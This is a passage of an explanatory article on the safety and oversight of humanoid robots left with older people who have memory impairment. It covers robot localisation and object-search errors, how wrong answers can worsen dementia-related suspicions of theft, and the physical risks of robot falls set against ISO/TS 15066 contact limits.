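# Safety and oversight of humanoid robots left in older people's homes while caregivers are away

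## What home humanoids are and who would be left alone with them

A humanoid robot has a human-like body, usually with a head that carries cameras, a torso and two arms, on top of legs, wheels or a fixed base. Until recently, these robots worked mostly in laboratories and factories. Since 2025, several companies have offered them for private homes, to tidy, cook, fetch things and talk. Some researchers and makers also imagine them helping an older person at home while the caregiver (the relative, friend or paid worker who normally looks after that person) is out. How safe that would be depends on the robot and, just as much, on what the person can still do and whether anybody else is watching.

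### Mild cognitive impairment and dementia

Many of the older people who would be left alone with a humanoid have some memory loss. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person largely independent. Someone with MCI does worse on memory tests than most people of the same age and may miss appointments or repeat a question. They still shop and pay bills, and often live alone, with the help of lists and a calendar. MCI may progress to dementia, stay the same for years or improve.

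Dementia is cognitive decline severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Its most common cause is Alzheimer's disease. Early on, a person may need help only with complicated tasks such as managing money or medicines. Later, they also need help with cooking, dressing and washing. Dementia differs from mild cognitive impairment (MCI) in that the person loses independence in daily life. This loss is gradual, so a person can be near the boundary between the two for a long time.

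When a person is alone with a robot, the obvious concern is memory for recent events. A person with MCI may forget where their glasses are, or that the robot starts a tour of the rooms at eleven, and a note on the fridge will often be enough. Memory loss in dementia can be much worse. The person may forget what the robot is for, or that there is one in the house at all, and find an unfamiliar machine in the hall. Explaining the robot on the day it is delivered does not help much if the person has forgotten the explanation by the evening.

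Judging whether a robot has made a mistake is hard because the person has to compare its answer with their own memory. Suppose the robot says the keys are on the kitchen table, and they are not there. Someone with MCI would probably look, find nothing and conclude that the robot was wrong, but someone with dementia may search the table several times or decide that somebody has taken the keys. Dementia also tends to make people less aware of their own lapses, so they may reject the robot's answer when it is right.

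Someone left alone with a robot may also need to call for help. Clinicians class using a telephone as one of the more complex everyday tasks, which dementia usually impairs before washing or dressing. A person with MCI can normally phone a relative or an ambulance, though perhaps more slowly under stress. A person with dementia may not recognise an emergency, or may forget the alarm button around their neck. These abilities vary with the cause of the illness and from day to day. Some dementias affect judgement or vision well before memory. A diagnosis alone is therefore not enough to judge whether someone is safe with a robot for three hours.

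### Walking, rolling and tabletop robots

Humanoid robots have different kinds of bodies, which fail in different ways. The best-known walking model for the home is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft outer body, and its motors move its limbs by pulling on tendons. According to the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), it can lift more than 68 kilograms and carry about 25. 1X also calls NEO the safest humanoid on earth in the announcement, but gives no test result to support the claim. A robot on two legs has to keep its balance all the time, even when standing still.

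A robot on a wheeled base doesn't have to balance itself to stay upright. Such robots range from a column with a screen, to a base with a single arm, to machines most people would call humanoids. SeeLight S1, made by GigaAI in Wuhan, China, is one of these humanoids. In *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*, the China News Service reporter 武 (2026) described a rounded machine 1.67 metres tall, with grippers for hands and a wheeled chassis for feet, which moved steadily and almost silently and ran for eight hours on a two-hour charge. Its wheels are little use on stairs, and it takes up a fair amount of floor, though less than a square metre. Its developers want to shrink the volume of the base by 60 per cent so that it can move through narrow passages and small flats.

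Both NEO and the S1 are mobile robots, which move around the home by themselves. A tabletop humanoid has a head or face, sometimes with a torso and small arms, and stays where somebody puts it. It cannot topple onto a person crossing the room or go and look in the bedroom, but it can still listen, film, talk and give a wrong answer. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a 1X video in which a factory-reject NEO head, without a body, picks a film on request and starts it on the television. The head by itself has the cameras, microphones, speakers and internet connection.

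Because these robots differ, evidence about one type may not apply to another. Weeks of trouble-free conversation with a tabletop robot do not show whether a 30-kilogram walking robot will stay upright beside an armchair, and a wheeled robot that stays upright may still be very poor at noticing that someone is ill.

### John, Brian and the missing keys

In *Mutual Understanding between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs*, Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti (2025) give one of the more detailed examples of the arrangement. They use a fictional scenario, not the record of a trial, to explain software they built for assistive robots.

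John is starting to show mild symptoms of dementia. He often misplaces his house keys, glasses and walking stick. Brian, his primary caregiver, joins a pilot study that places commercial humanoid robots in selected households to help older patients while their caregivers are away. On the day of delivery, the researchers use the robot to map the house. During set-up, the user picks a few belongings for the robot to learn to recognise. From then on, the robot makes monitoring rounds, going through the rooms and noting where it last saw each item, and John can ask it for one of them.

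The researchers in the story want to know how often the robot can "accurately retrieve" John's belongings, but here that means locating an object and notifying the user. The robot does not pick anything up, because the system is still under development and Celino and colleagues want to avoid damage and incidents. This removes a good deal of risk, since a robot that never grasps cannot drop a glass or hand someone the wrong bottle of pills. However, it still drives or walks through the house while John is there, and it could give him a wrong answer about his keys.

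The scenario describes John's symptoms but gives no diagnosis, so he could have either MCI or dementia. Brian decides to join the study, and there is no mention of whether John agrees. Nobody appears to be watching while Brian is out. Celino and colleagues also point out that the robot takes an instruction and begins its search without telling the user what it plans to do. Most users would find this a small annoyance, but John may have forgotten his request by then, in which case he will see a machine set off through his house for no reason he knows of.

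### Who is watching

The simplest form of supervision is a caregiver in the room, who can correct the robot's wrong answers, notice when it is heading for a rug, and step between it and John or switch it off. A researcher who sits in on a test does the same job. A good result therefore reflects the robot and the researcher together, and may be weak evidence of how the robot would perform alone.

Remote supervision means that someone outside the home can see through the robot's cameras, receive its alerts or step in. The supervisor might be a daughter who gets a message on her phone at work, or a company employee who steers the robot, as 1X's staff do for chores NEO has not learned. How much the supervisor knows depends on what the cameras cover and whether the connection holds. They can speak to John, stop the robot or phone a neighbour, but they cannot help him up off the floor.

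There may also be nobody watching, which leaves only the robot's software and the older person, who becomes the robot's supervisor whether or not anyone intended it. If the robot is wrong about the keys, John is the only person in the house who could notice. This can also happen by accident, when the internet connection drops or the daughter goes into a meeting with her phone on silent.

Makers mostly describe unattended robots working in empty houses. 1X invites owners to give NEO a list of chores, set a time and "come back to a cleaner space every day". China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the S1 cooks breakfast, then does the laundry and cleans the toilet once the residents have left for work. A mistake in an empty house damages property, such as crockery or a carpet. The most important difference in John's house is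 that the person who goes out is the one who could have corrected a mistake.

Even so, older people are already asking for it. The S1's maker received more than 2,000 messages about its planned trial, including one from a couple, both 75, who live without help and struggle with cooking and cleaning. They hoped a robot would do the housework, remind them to take their medication and chat with them.

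### What a household can buy or try in December 2026

1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. Early buyers pay $20,000, which includes priority delivery in 2026, and a $499-a-month subscription is to follow. The company planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to expand to other markets from 2027. In July 2026, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that delivery was expected at the end of the year, that a $200 deposit held a place, and that human operators would control the robot at first. In the same week, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO's hands, which can sense touch and control their force, were impressive hardware but still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.

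It is unconfirmed whether any customer now has one. In late October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра published *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) ("Humanoids have finally arrived in people's flats, but with one awkward catch"). The article bases the claim of arrival on NEO being on sale, and the catch is that an operator in a virtual-reality headset runs the robot. Nine days later, on 3 November, Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" and noted that 1X's chief executive had promised robots in homes before the year was out. No confirmed delivery to a customer's home had come to light by then. If 1X has shipped its first robots in the weeks since, they have been in homes too briefly to provide any evidence about older people.

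Tesla is further behind. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, now aims to deliver its humanoid, Optimus, to customers in late 2027, and blames the delay on the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, October 2026).

The Wuhan trial is less clear, because the reports use the number 100 for both a planned loan and a batch already in testing. In June 2026 the S1's maker announced that it would lend 100 robots to ordinary households free of charge, starting in the third quarter. Families with older people, children or pets could apply. But 武 also reported that a first batch of 100 robots was already in residential communities for testing, and Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, described that batch as in household testing. The journalists watched a demonstration in a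 model apartment of about 150 square metres, where a robot took just under eight minutes to fetch bread, heat some chicken and serve it. None of the reports makes clear who, if anyone, lives with the robots in the first batch.

The third quarter ended on 30 September, and no report has confirmed that the free household trial began. The latest source is a piece of company publicity from 25 August, 今日热点网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026). It describes the S1 working in a residential community in Wuhan, but it is mainly about a plan to try the robots as greeters and guides in furniture malls and does not mention the 100 free places. The trial may have started without publicity or been delayed.

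Even if the plan goes ahead, it was not set up to test care. In June, the S1 could do seven household jobs by itself, including heating food, washing dishes and folding clothes, but it had yet to learn to keep people company and look after them. China Daily reported that participants would get guidance and a way to send feedback, and that the company would collect data from the robot's work with their informed consent. The reported plans do not cover who, if anyone, would watch the robot while it worked.

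Some Chinese households can rent a robot today. In *机器人进家*, 胡 (2026) found one maker at a Shanghai trade fair in July, 未来不远, offering a home robot for 3,000 yuan a month (about $440). Its co-founder put the number of paying households at more than 500, without any breakdown of who lives in them. Two other exhibitors showed robots doing housework. Fourier's walking robot fetched an apple on request and 千寻智能's robot put a bowl in a dishwasher, but staff from both firms said these were demonstrations and that they had no plans yet to enter homes. Several makers at the fair had turned instead to small robots for companionship and teaching, including one humanoid less than a metre tall. By the end of August another brand, Qiyuan, had put its robots on sale, which 雷峰网's *启元机器人开卖，人形机器人迎来进家庭时刻* described as the moment when humanoids enter the home.

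## How a robot locates itself and a lost object, and where errors arise

When John asks where his keys are, the robot's answer depends on where it was when it last saw them, how far away they were and in which direction, and whether anyone has moved them since. A mistake about any of these can send him to the wrong place, and he cannot tell from the answer which mistake the robot made.

### From a floor plan to "keys on the coffee table"

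The software that Celino and colleagues built starts with a two-dimensional map, little more than a floor plan, which the researchers make on delivery day. On every monitoring round, the robot then compares its sensor readings with this map to estimate its position and heading (localisation).

The robot's camera records a colour picture and the distance to each surface in view. Software turns the distances into a three-dimensional cloud of points, while a recognition program searches the picture for John's belongings. It was trained to recognise them from only a few photographs taken during set-up, and it is small enough to run on a processor plugged into the robot.

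Recognition marks a flat region of the picture. The software selects the points that belong to the keys and fits the smallest box around them, tilted to match how the keys lie. It stores the box in a database as an object record. When it sights an object later, it updates the existing record if the centres of the boxes match, and otherwise creates a new one. If no new sighting confirms where an object is, the software should delete the record.

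The plan becomes a semantic map when it also records room names, furniture and the relations between objects. Geometric tests on the boxes determine which everyday phrases apply, such as "near", "left of" and "on top of". Celino and colleagues prefer "keys on coffee table" to "keys North of main door", since few people know which way is north in their own home. When John asks for the keys, the robot goes to their last recorded location. If they aren't there, it searches the whole home and updates the map as it goes.

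Celino and colleagues describe this method but do not give a success rate. Every step after the first depends on localisation, so a localisation error affects all of those steps.

### How the robot estimates its own position

A robot can track its position by counting wheel turns or steps, but wheels slip and feet slide, and the small errors add up. The standard remedy is to assign a probability to every possible position and heading, and to update these probabilities with each new measurement. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011) described this method in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* and used it on two wheeled robots that guided visitors around museums in Bonn and Washington.

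Let l stand for one position and heading, and Bel(l) for the probability that the robot is there (its "belief"). When the robot moves, the software calculates

new Bel(l) = sum over all l′ of P(l | a, l′) × Bel(l′)

Here a is the movement that the wheels report, and P(l | a, l′) is the chance that this movement takes the robot from l′ to l. The probabilities shift along with the robot and blur a little, because the reported movement is never exact. When a sensor reading s arrives, the software calculates

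new Bel(l) = α × P(s | l) × Bel(l)

P(s | l) is the chance of getting reading s at position l, according to the map, and α scales the results so they add up to one. In Fox and colleagues' example, a robot with no idea where it is detects a door, so the probability rises beside every door on the map. The robot moves on a metre and detects another door, and only one position fits both readings well.

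The method can fail when furniture moves or when rooms look alike. In the second formula, P(s | l) comes from the map, and the basic version of the method assumes that nothing in the house changes except the robot's position. If John pushes the sofa half a metre along the wall, the position that best fits the map may no longer be the true one. When two bedrooms have the same shape and much the same furniture, a reading is equally likely in both, so multiplying by P(s | l) leaves the odds between them unchanged until the robot finds something that differs.

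Being carried is worse for a robot's position estimate, because its wheels don't turn. If a visitor lifts a small robot out of the hall and puts it down in the bedroom, the robot still assigns nearly all the probability to the hall. Its true position has a probability close to zero, and multiplying that by even a good match with the map still gives a small number. Engineers call this the kidnapped robot problem. Pushing a heavier robot aside could have a similar effect if its wheels slip.

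Fox and colleagues dealt with museum crowds by having the robot ignore sensor readings that probably came from things not on its map. This helps when people walk past, but if much of the furniture in a home has moved, the robot has fewer readings to rely on.

*Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (Bilevich, Buber and Halperin, 2026) reports a test of robot localization in an apartment of about 70 square metres. The researchers used a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a map that was a few days old. Ordinary use had shifted the furniture slightly since the map was made. A widely used probabilistic localization program misjudged the robot's heading by 0.184 radians on average, or about 10.5 degrees. The researchers' own method was off by about 1.4 degrees.

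The researchers then picked the robot up and put it down in ten places, with people standing nearby and some of the furniture moved again. The standard program recovered in two of the ten, taking almost a minute on average, even though the researchers had told it to start again from scratch, which John probably would not know to do. The new method recovered every time, in about 12 seconds. It uses sixteen distance readings to work out every position that could fit, starting afresh each time, and allows for up to three in ten readings hitting something that is not on the map. Many moving obstacles can still make it lose its place for a while.

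Robots still have difficulty locating themselves in places that look alike. *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (2025) describes relocation tests at eight positions in each of two environments, with twenty attempts per position. Success fell at the few positions that the sensors could barely tell apart. An attempt counted as successful if the robot's estimated position was within half a metre of the truth and its estimated heading within 30 degrees. A robot can begin correcting itself from such an estimate, but if it recorded an object's location at that moment, the record could be two metres out.

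### What five degrees does to a set of keys

A smaller heading error also matters. As an illustration, suppose the robot sees John's keys 4 metres away while its estimated heading is 5 degrees off. The software places the keys at the right distance but in the wrong direction. For small angles, the displacement is roughly the distance multiplied by the angle in radians:

4 m × 0.087 = 0.35 m

If the robot misjudges its heading by about 5 degrees, it will record keys 2 metres away about 17 centimetres from their true place, and keys 4 metres away about 35 centimetres off. The larger error could move the keys from the edge of the coffee table to the armchair in the robot's record. If they lie near an inside wall, the record may put them in the next room. With the 10.5-degree average error that Bilevich and colleagues measured for the standard program, an object 4 metres away would be recorded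 about 74 centimetres from its true place. Any error in the robot's estimate of its own position would add to this.

The spoken answer may still be right. If the robot measures the keys and the coffee table in the same view, their recorded positions shift together and "on the coffee table" remains true. The answer is wrong if the robot recorded the table's position on an earlier round, when it had a better estimate of its heading.

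A walking robot also locates objects more accurately when it is closer to them. In 17 trials with a humanoid, *PhysHSI* (2025) compared the robot's estimate of an object's position with a motion-capture system. From far away, the estimate was off by about 0.35 metres. Within 2.4 metres, where the camera could read a printed marker, the average error was 0.05 metres. John's keys would not normally have such a marker, so the close-range error for them would probably be larger.

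Localisation error matters less when the robot makes a fresh search than when it answers from a stored record without going to look, because a searching robot can steer towards what its camera sees now. *ERA* (2026) let the robot's position estimate drift in 1,000 simulated searches. Even when the estimate ended almost a metre and 11.4 degrees out on average, the robot kept 95 per cent of the success rate it had with perfect localisation.

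### Duplicate, merged and outdated records

Matching sightings by the centre of a box works as long as the errors are smaller than the gaps between objects. Suppose the robot locates the keys correctly at 10 a.m. but makes a 5-degree error at 1 p.m. The second box lies 35 centimetres from the first, so the software may create a second record for the same keys, and the robot could then give John either location. If Brian's reading glasses lie next to John's, the software may merge both pairs into one record, and the robot could send John to the wrong pair. A stricter matching rule reduces these mergers but produces more duplicates.

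A robot could also learn whose glasses are whose. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes how a robot can infer who owns an object from the people it has seen handling it, so that it finds the right backpack when someone says "find my backpack". The robot has to watch the household for a long time to learn this.

Deciding when to delete a record is harder than it looks. If the robot passes the coffee table and detects no keys, they may have gone, but a newspaper may also be covering them, or the camera may have been pointing at the window. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search*, count a missed sighting only to the extent that the robot had a chance to see the spot. Their system, ECROM, estimates how often an object lies on a given surface, θ. Each past round multiplies the weight of a possible value of θ by

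1 + θ × c × (Λ − 1)

where c is the share of the surface that the camera covered, and Λ is how much likelier the detector's response would be with the object in view than without it. As an illustration, take a blank response with Λ = 0.2 and the possibility that the keys are on the table 80 per cent of the time. A full view of the empty table cuts the weight of that possibility to 0.36 of what it was, compared with the possibility that the keys are never there. A glimpse of a tenth of the table cuts it only to 0.94. In simulated homes, ECROM succeeded in 58.7 per cent of searches with the c term and 52 per cent without it, though a difference of that size could be chance.

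Celino and colleagues also admit that their software updates every record in the same way, even though the record of a sofa may stay correct for years and the record of a set of keys for only a few hours.

A second illustrative calculation shows how fast that matters. Suppose John moves his keys 0.25 times an hour on average, at random moments and always to a new place, and the robot makes a round every three hours. The chance that the keys are still where the robot saw them t hours ago is e^(−0.25t). The average over the three hours between rounds is

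(1 − e^(−0.75)) / 0.75 ≈ 0.70

The record therefore has about a 70 per cent chance of being right at a random moment, but only a 47 per cent chance just before the next round. If the robot recognises the keys on 90 per cent of its rounds and deletes the record whenever it misses them, the chance at a random moment falls to about 63 per cent. Hourly rounds with perfect recognition would raise it to 88 per cent, but the robot would pass through John's rooms three times as often.

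This example assumes a rate of movement that is probably a little high for most belongings. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulated homes where residents moved objects 106 to 213 times a day. That is perhaps two or three moves for each object that moved at all, compared with four in a 16-hour day for John's keys. People also tend to put keys back on the same hook, so an old record stays right for longer. But John asks when the keys are not where he expected, often because he has moved them and forgotten, and the record is more likely to be out of date then than at a random moment.

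### Tags and robot memories

A simpler way to find keys is to use an item locator, which makes a tag on the keys beep when the user presses a button on a base unit. According to *State-of-the-Art Sensors for Remote Care of People with Dementia during a Pandemic*, research teams in Ireland, England, Norway and Finland tried such locators with people with dementia. The samples were small, and participants dropped out because the 2003 prototype kept failing. Newer tags may well be more reliable.

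A robot can also read radio tags, but they give only a rough position. *Evaluation of an indoor localization system for a mobile robot* (2020) puts the accuracy of cheap passive tags at 1 to 5 metres. *RFID Localisation For Internet Of Things Smart Homes* (2017) describes a more accurate system, LANDMARC, with half of its errors within a metre and none above two. This is often enough to identify the room an object is in, but not the table it is on. Tags do let the robot tell one tagged set of keys from another, and they can work under a cushion. The robot still has to get near the tag, however, and *The AMIRO Social Robotics Framework* reports that the ENRICHME robot's fixed route caused many of its object-finding faults in people's homes.

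Cameras need no tags, and most recent studies try to make better use of what the cameras have already recorded. Celino and colleagues' robot starts from a single last known place. Wang and Srivastava tested a simple rule that keeps every room in which the robot has seen an object and checks the most recent first. The rule beat language models that wrote nightly summaries of where things were. Those models found the object within three rooms in only 85 to 87 per cent of cases. When one simulated resident fell ill and stayed at home, accuracy for the affected objects dropped to about a third on the first day with every method, and it dropped about as sharply when the resident recovered. An older person's return from hospital might disrupt a robot's records in the same way.

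ECROM instead learns where things usually are, an extension that Celino and colleagues suggest for their own system. Its researchers tested it on a one-armed wheeled robot after ten mapping trips around an office floor. In *OASIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot returns to the spot where it took its best picture of the object, to compare the old view with the new one. If the object is gone, the software searches the pictures taken on the way there, then uses a language model to pick another piece of furniture to check. *Decide Before You Move* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that uses a language model to predict which furniture the object is likely to be near. *OpenGuide* (2025) describes a robot meant to find things for people with visual impairments.

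| Method | Where researchers tested it | Objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Last-seen rule, Wang and Srivastava | Ten simulated homes | Right room first time 82.1%, within three rooms 95.0% |
| ECROM, Wang and colleagues | Ten simulated homes | 58.7%, against 40.0% for a memory of the latest state |
| ECROM, Wang and colleagues | Office floor of about 500 m² | 14 of 15, against 10 and 11 for two rival methods |
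| OASIS, Liao and colleagues | Mock home with three rooms | 26 of 30, or 23 of 30 after objects had moved |
| *Decide Before You Move* | Laboratory of over 200 m² | 13 of 15 |
| *OpenGuide* | Student apartment of about 44 m² | About half |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks were so different. The last-seen rule only had to choose the right room, and the simulated robot then saw everything in it. In ECROM's simulated searches, the object was missing from the home in 22 of 150 trials, and those 22 all counted as failures. In ECROM's office trials, an operator confirmed each find, so a false detection did not end the search, but nobody would be there to do this if John were alone in the house. None of the tests measured how well the robot helped an older person with memory loss.

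The failures are as relevant to John as the success rates. OASIS missed small items such as a remote control. The robot in *Decide Before You Move* overlooked an object on the floor because it was searching around furniture. ECROM leaves out the floor, even though dropped keys and walking sticks end up there.

Other lost objects are behind closed doors, where a camera on a monitoring round cannot see them. Suh, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Misplacement of something inside the refrigerator is not a sign of dementia*, asked 2,172 people with memory complaints whether they had ever put something like a phone or a remote control in the fridge. Fifty-five had, and the researchers linked this to depression rather than dementia. *Knowing Where to Look* (2026) describes a two-armed wheeled humanoid that searches closed containers by choosing the right drawer or cabinet and opening it. Such a robot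 reintroduces some of the physical risk that Celino and colleagues avoided by not letting their robot grasp anything.

A robot can also update its map as objects move. *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Schoellig, 2025) reports a system that does this and finds objects about 14 per cent faster than a robot that patrols the whole area. Searches still take time. In one *OpenGuide* run, the robot took about six minutes to begin exploring the bathroom, where it was to find a toothbrush.

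John cannot help with a search like this because Celino and colleagues' robot does not announce its plans. If he knew it was heading for the bedroom, he could say he had just looked there. Celino and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate the robot's programmed actions into ordinary sentences.

### When the right answer is "I don't know"

Most of these tests score a robot on finding objects, and few measure what it does when the object is absent. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) tested several kinds of robot memory with 100 questions about each of eight recorded apartments. The object was absent in 30 per cent of the questions. For those questions, systems in which a language model chose from written descriptions of the pictures correctly reported the absence at most 9 per cent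 of the time and otherwise gave a location.

The model may infer that an object is present even when the description doesn't mention it. For example, it may infer dish soap from a description of a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner. This often helps when the object is there, but it produces a false answer when it isn't.

Adding a second program that checks the five most promising pictures for the object raised the rate of correct "not here" answers to 92.5 per cent, but this stricter system found only 63.8 per cent of the objects that were present. When a language model weighed the descriptions and the picture check together, the system found 78.3 per cent of the objects present, and its rate of correct "not here" answers was 77.5 per cent. On a small wheeled robot in a group of campus rooms, the stricter system gave a false location for one of 15 absent objects.

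Even a perfect picture check would not solve the problem of outdated records, because the program looks at stored pictures. It can confirm that the keys were on the table when the robot passed, but not that they are still there. The robot can go and look again before it answers, or it can say when it saw them: "I saw your keys on the coffee table at ten this morning." John may find an answer with a time harder to use, but it is more honest than giving the place alone.

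### What a wrong answer can do to someone with memory loss

John would probably often ask the robot to find things. In *Assessing what matters most to patients with or at risk for Alzheimer's*, 52 of 60 people with Alzheimer's or at risk of it lost or misplaced things, including ten of the twelve in the earliest group. About 62 per cent of carers find such losses stressful, according to *State-of-the-Art Sensors*. A robot that found things reliably would help. But if John asked four questions a day, a robot that is right 95 per cent of the time would give him a wrong answer about once every five days.

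The mildest consequence of a wrong answer is a wasted search, and how much that matters depends on what John is looking for. If the robot sends him to the wrong room for his walking stick, he walks there without it. No robot study appears to have measured how long people search after a wrong answer, or whether they fall while searching.

Medicines are more dangerous. In the same interviews, 28 of the 60 people forgot to take them, ranging from one of twelve in the earliest group to ten of twelve in each of the two most advanced. Such a person might ask the robot where the tablets are. The robot might confuse two packets that differ only in their small print, as OASIS confused beige pillows with white ones. A language model that guesses where the dish soap is might also guess that the tablets are in a bathroom cabinet. Even the right packet can do harm if the person has forgotten taking the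 morning dose. These errors are plausible but unobserved, and no robot study appears to have measured how often a wrong answer leads someone to take the wrong medicine or a second dose. Until one does, it seems sensible to leave medicines off the list of objects the robot learns to find.

Clinicians know much more about suspicions of theft. Ishimaru, Kanemoto and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe an 88-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who was convinced that a neighbour had stolen her wallet. She usually kept it on a shelf in the living room, but sometimes hid it for safety, for instance under the bed. She had scored 23 out of 30 on a common test of memory and thinking, so her impairment was fairly mild. *Clinical and Structural Differences in Delusions Across Diagnoses* places psychotic symptoms such as these beliefs mainly in the middle to later stages of Alzheimer's disease.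 Such beliefs are also common in other dementias. Tzeng, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Delusions in Patients with Dementia with Lewy Bodies and the Associated Factors*, found that 35.3 per cent of 207 patients believed other people were stealing.

*Are clinical delusions adaptive?* explains how someone who cannot remember moving a wallet may come to believe it was stolen, because theft would explain why it is missing. Reasoned argument usually does not change this belief. The person often accuses their caregiver, who finds this extremely distressing.

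A robot could make this worse. Suppose it tells the woman in the case report that her wallet is on the shelf, based on a record made before she put it under the bed. When she finds the shelf empty, she has what sounds like independent evidence that the wallet was there and somebody took it. She may also suspect the robot, since it goes from room to room for reasons she may not remember. *An approach to and the rationale for the pharmacological management* notes that in severe cases, people with dementia believe that others come into the home to hide or steal things. A robot that found the wallet under the bed might equally calm her down, at least that time. No robot study appears to have measured either effect.

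## How a walking robot can injure someone, and why stopping it is hard

A robot's body can injure someone directly, whereas a wrong answer about a wallet can harm them only through what they do next. No study appears to have counted injuries from humanoids in older people's homes, so estimates of the risk have to rely on mechanics, contact limits written for factory workers, and a few news reports and lawsuits.

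### The energy of a fall

A two-legged robot can lose its balance if it catches a foot on a rug, a motor fails or someone leans on it. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes this as a danger for people with limited mobility, who may be unable to get out of the way. In the article, a man with dementia and his wife, who uses a wheelchair, have a slim wheeled robot instead.

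The energy released in a fall is

E = m × g × h

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is how far its centre of mass drops. For a 30-kilogram robot, about the weight of NEO, whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, this gives

30 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 235 joules

A 60-kilogram robot of the same height would release twice as much energy. The same formula works for a dropped pan or a falling person. A robot of mass m that walks into someone at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv².

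| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| 30 kg robot walks into someone at 1 m/s | 15 J |
| 2 kg pan falls 1 m | 20 J |
| 30 kg robot falls from a crouch (0.4 m) | 118 J |
| 30 kg robot falls from standing (0.8 m) | 235 J |
| 60 kg person falls from standing (0.7 m) | 412 J |
| 60 kg robot falls from standing (0.8 m) | 471 J |

If the robot topples like a stiff rod 1.6 metres long, its head hits the floor at about 6.9 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. It would hit someone in an armchair partway down. If its centre of mass had dropped only 0.3 metres by then, it would have released about 88 joules of energy. It could hit someone lying on the floor much harder. The floor, the furniture and the robot's own frame would absorb some of the energy.

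### What the published contact limits cover

The best-known contact limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people. For the chest, it allows a steady force of 140 newtons and a brief blow of twice that. It treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the energy of the largest permitted blow is

F² / 2k = 280² / 50,000 ≈ 1.6 joules

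A 30-kilogram robot releases about 150 times the energy limit when it falls. Even if only a tenth of that energy reached John's chest, it would still be about 15 times the limit.

Padding spreads the blow over a longer distance, and the average force is the energy divided by that distance. If the padding and John's chest together gave way by 5 centimetres, a tenth of the fall's energy would produce an average force of about 470 newtons, and all of it would produce about 4,700. To bring a direct hit with the full 235 joules down to 280 newtons, the padding and the body would have to give way by 84 centimetres. A soft cover therefore helps against bumps, but it can't bring the worst falls within the limit.

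The limits are the pressures at which contact began to hurt in a study of 100 healthy adults, so exceeding them does not necessarily injure someone. A healthy person can take a good deal more pressure before a bone breaks. The margin between pain and injury is probably smaller for a frail person. Osteoporosis weakens bones, old skin tears easily, and a knock on the head is more dangerous for someone who takes blood thinners. A person with dementia may also be unable to say that something hurts.

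The specification also assumes an accident in which part of an industrial robot touches or traps a worker, not one in which a whole robot falls on someone in a chair. It gives no permitted value for a moving blow to the skull or face. Comparing a fall with these limits can show that it far exceeds what engineers accept in workplaces, but not how likely it is to break an 80-year-old's ribs.

### Tripping, gripping, dropping and blocking

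A robot can make a person fall even if it stays upright itself. By the rough figures in the table, a 60-kilogram person falling from standing releases more energy than a 30-kilogram robot does, and ordinary falls break many older people's hips. A robot could cause such a fall by stopping behind John as he turns round, or by leaving a foot or a charging cable where he doesn't expect it. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a legal claim by a parking attendant in Tempe, who alleges that a Starship Technologies delivery robot knocked her to the ground at a university garage in 2023. The case is only loosely comparable, because the robot was wheeled and not humanoid, and she was at work, not frail and at home.

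Unsteady people tend to hold on to furniture as they cross a room, and they may reach for a robot that is standing where a chair usually is. A wheeled robot could roll away when they lean on it, and a walking one could fall over with them.

How hard a robot can grip or push depends more on the strength of its motors than on its weight. 1X advertises that NEO can lift more than 68 kilograms, which takes a force of about 670 newtons. Even divided between two arms, that is more than twice the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for steady pressure on a hand. A robot can measure the force it applies and let go at a set threshold. However, a full saucepan needs a firmer grip than a person's forearm, so the robot must recognise which it is holding to use the right threshold.

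Robots that cook or carry can also drop things. The wheeled S1 heats food by itself, so its normal work includes bringing hot dishes to people. Hot soup spilled in someone's lap can scald them even without a hard impact, and a 2-kilogram pan dropped on a foot could break a toe.

A robot that stops can also be a hazard. If it runs out of power in the bathroom doorway, a resident who walks with a stick may not be able to push its 30 kilograms aside and can't climb over it. A blocked doorway would be miserable at night and dangerous in a fire. Localisation error makes this more likely, since a robot whose position estimate is off by half a metre may park in a doorway when its map puts it beside one.

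### Why cutting the power can make things worse

The usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power. This works well for a robot on three or more wheels with suitable brakes. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared stops within about 13 centimetres, then stays where it is because its centre of mass is above its base. It can still tip on a step or a thick rug. If its centre of mass were 0.8 metres up and 25 centimetres in from the edge of the base, it would tip over at about 17 degrees.

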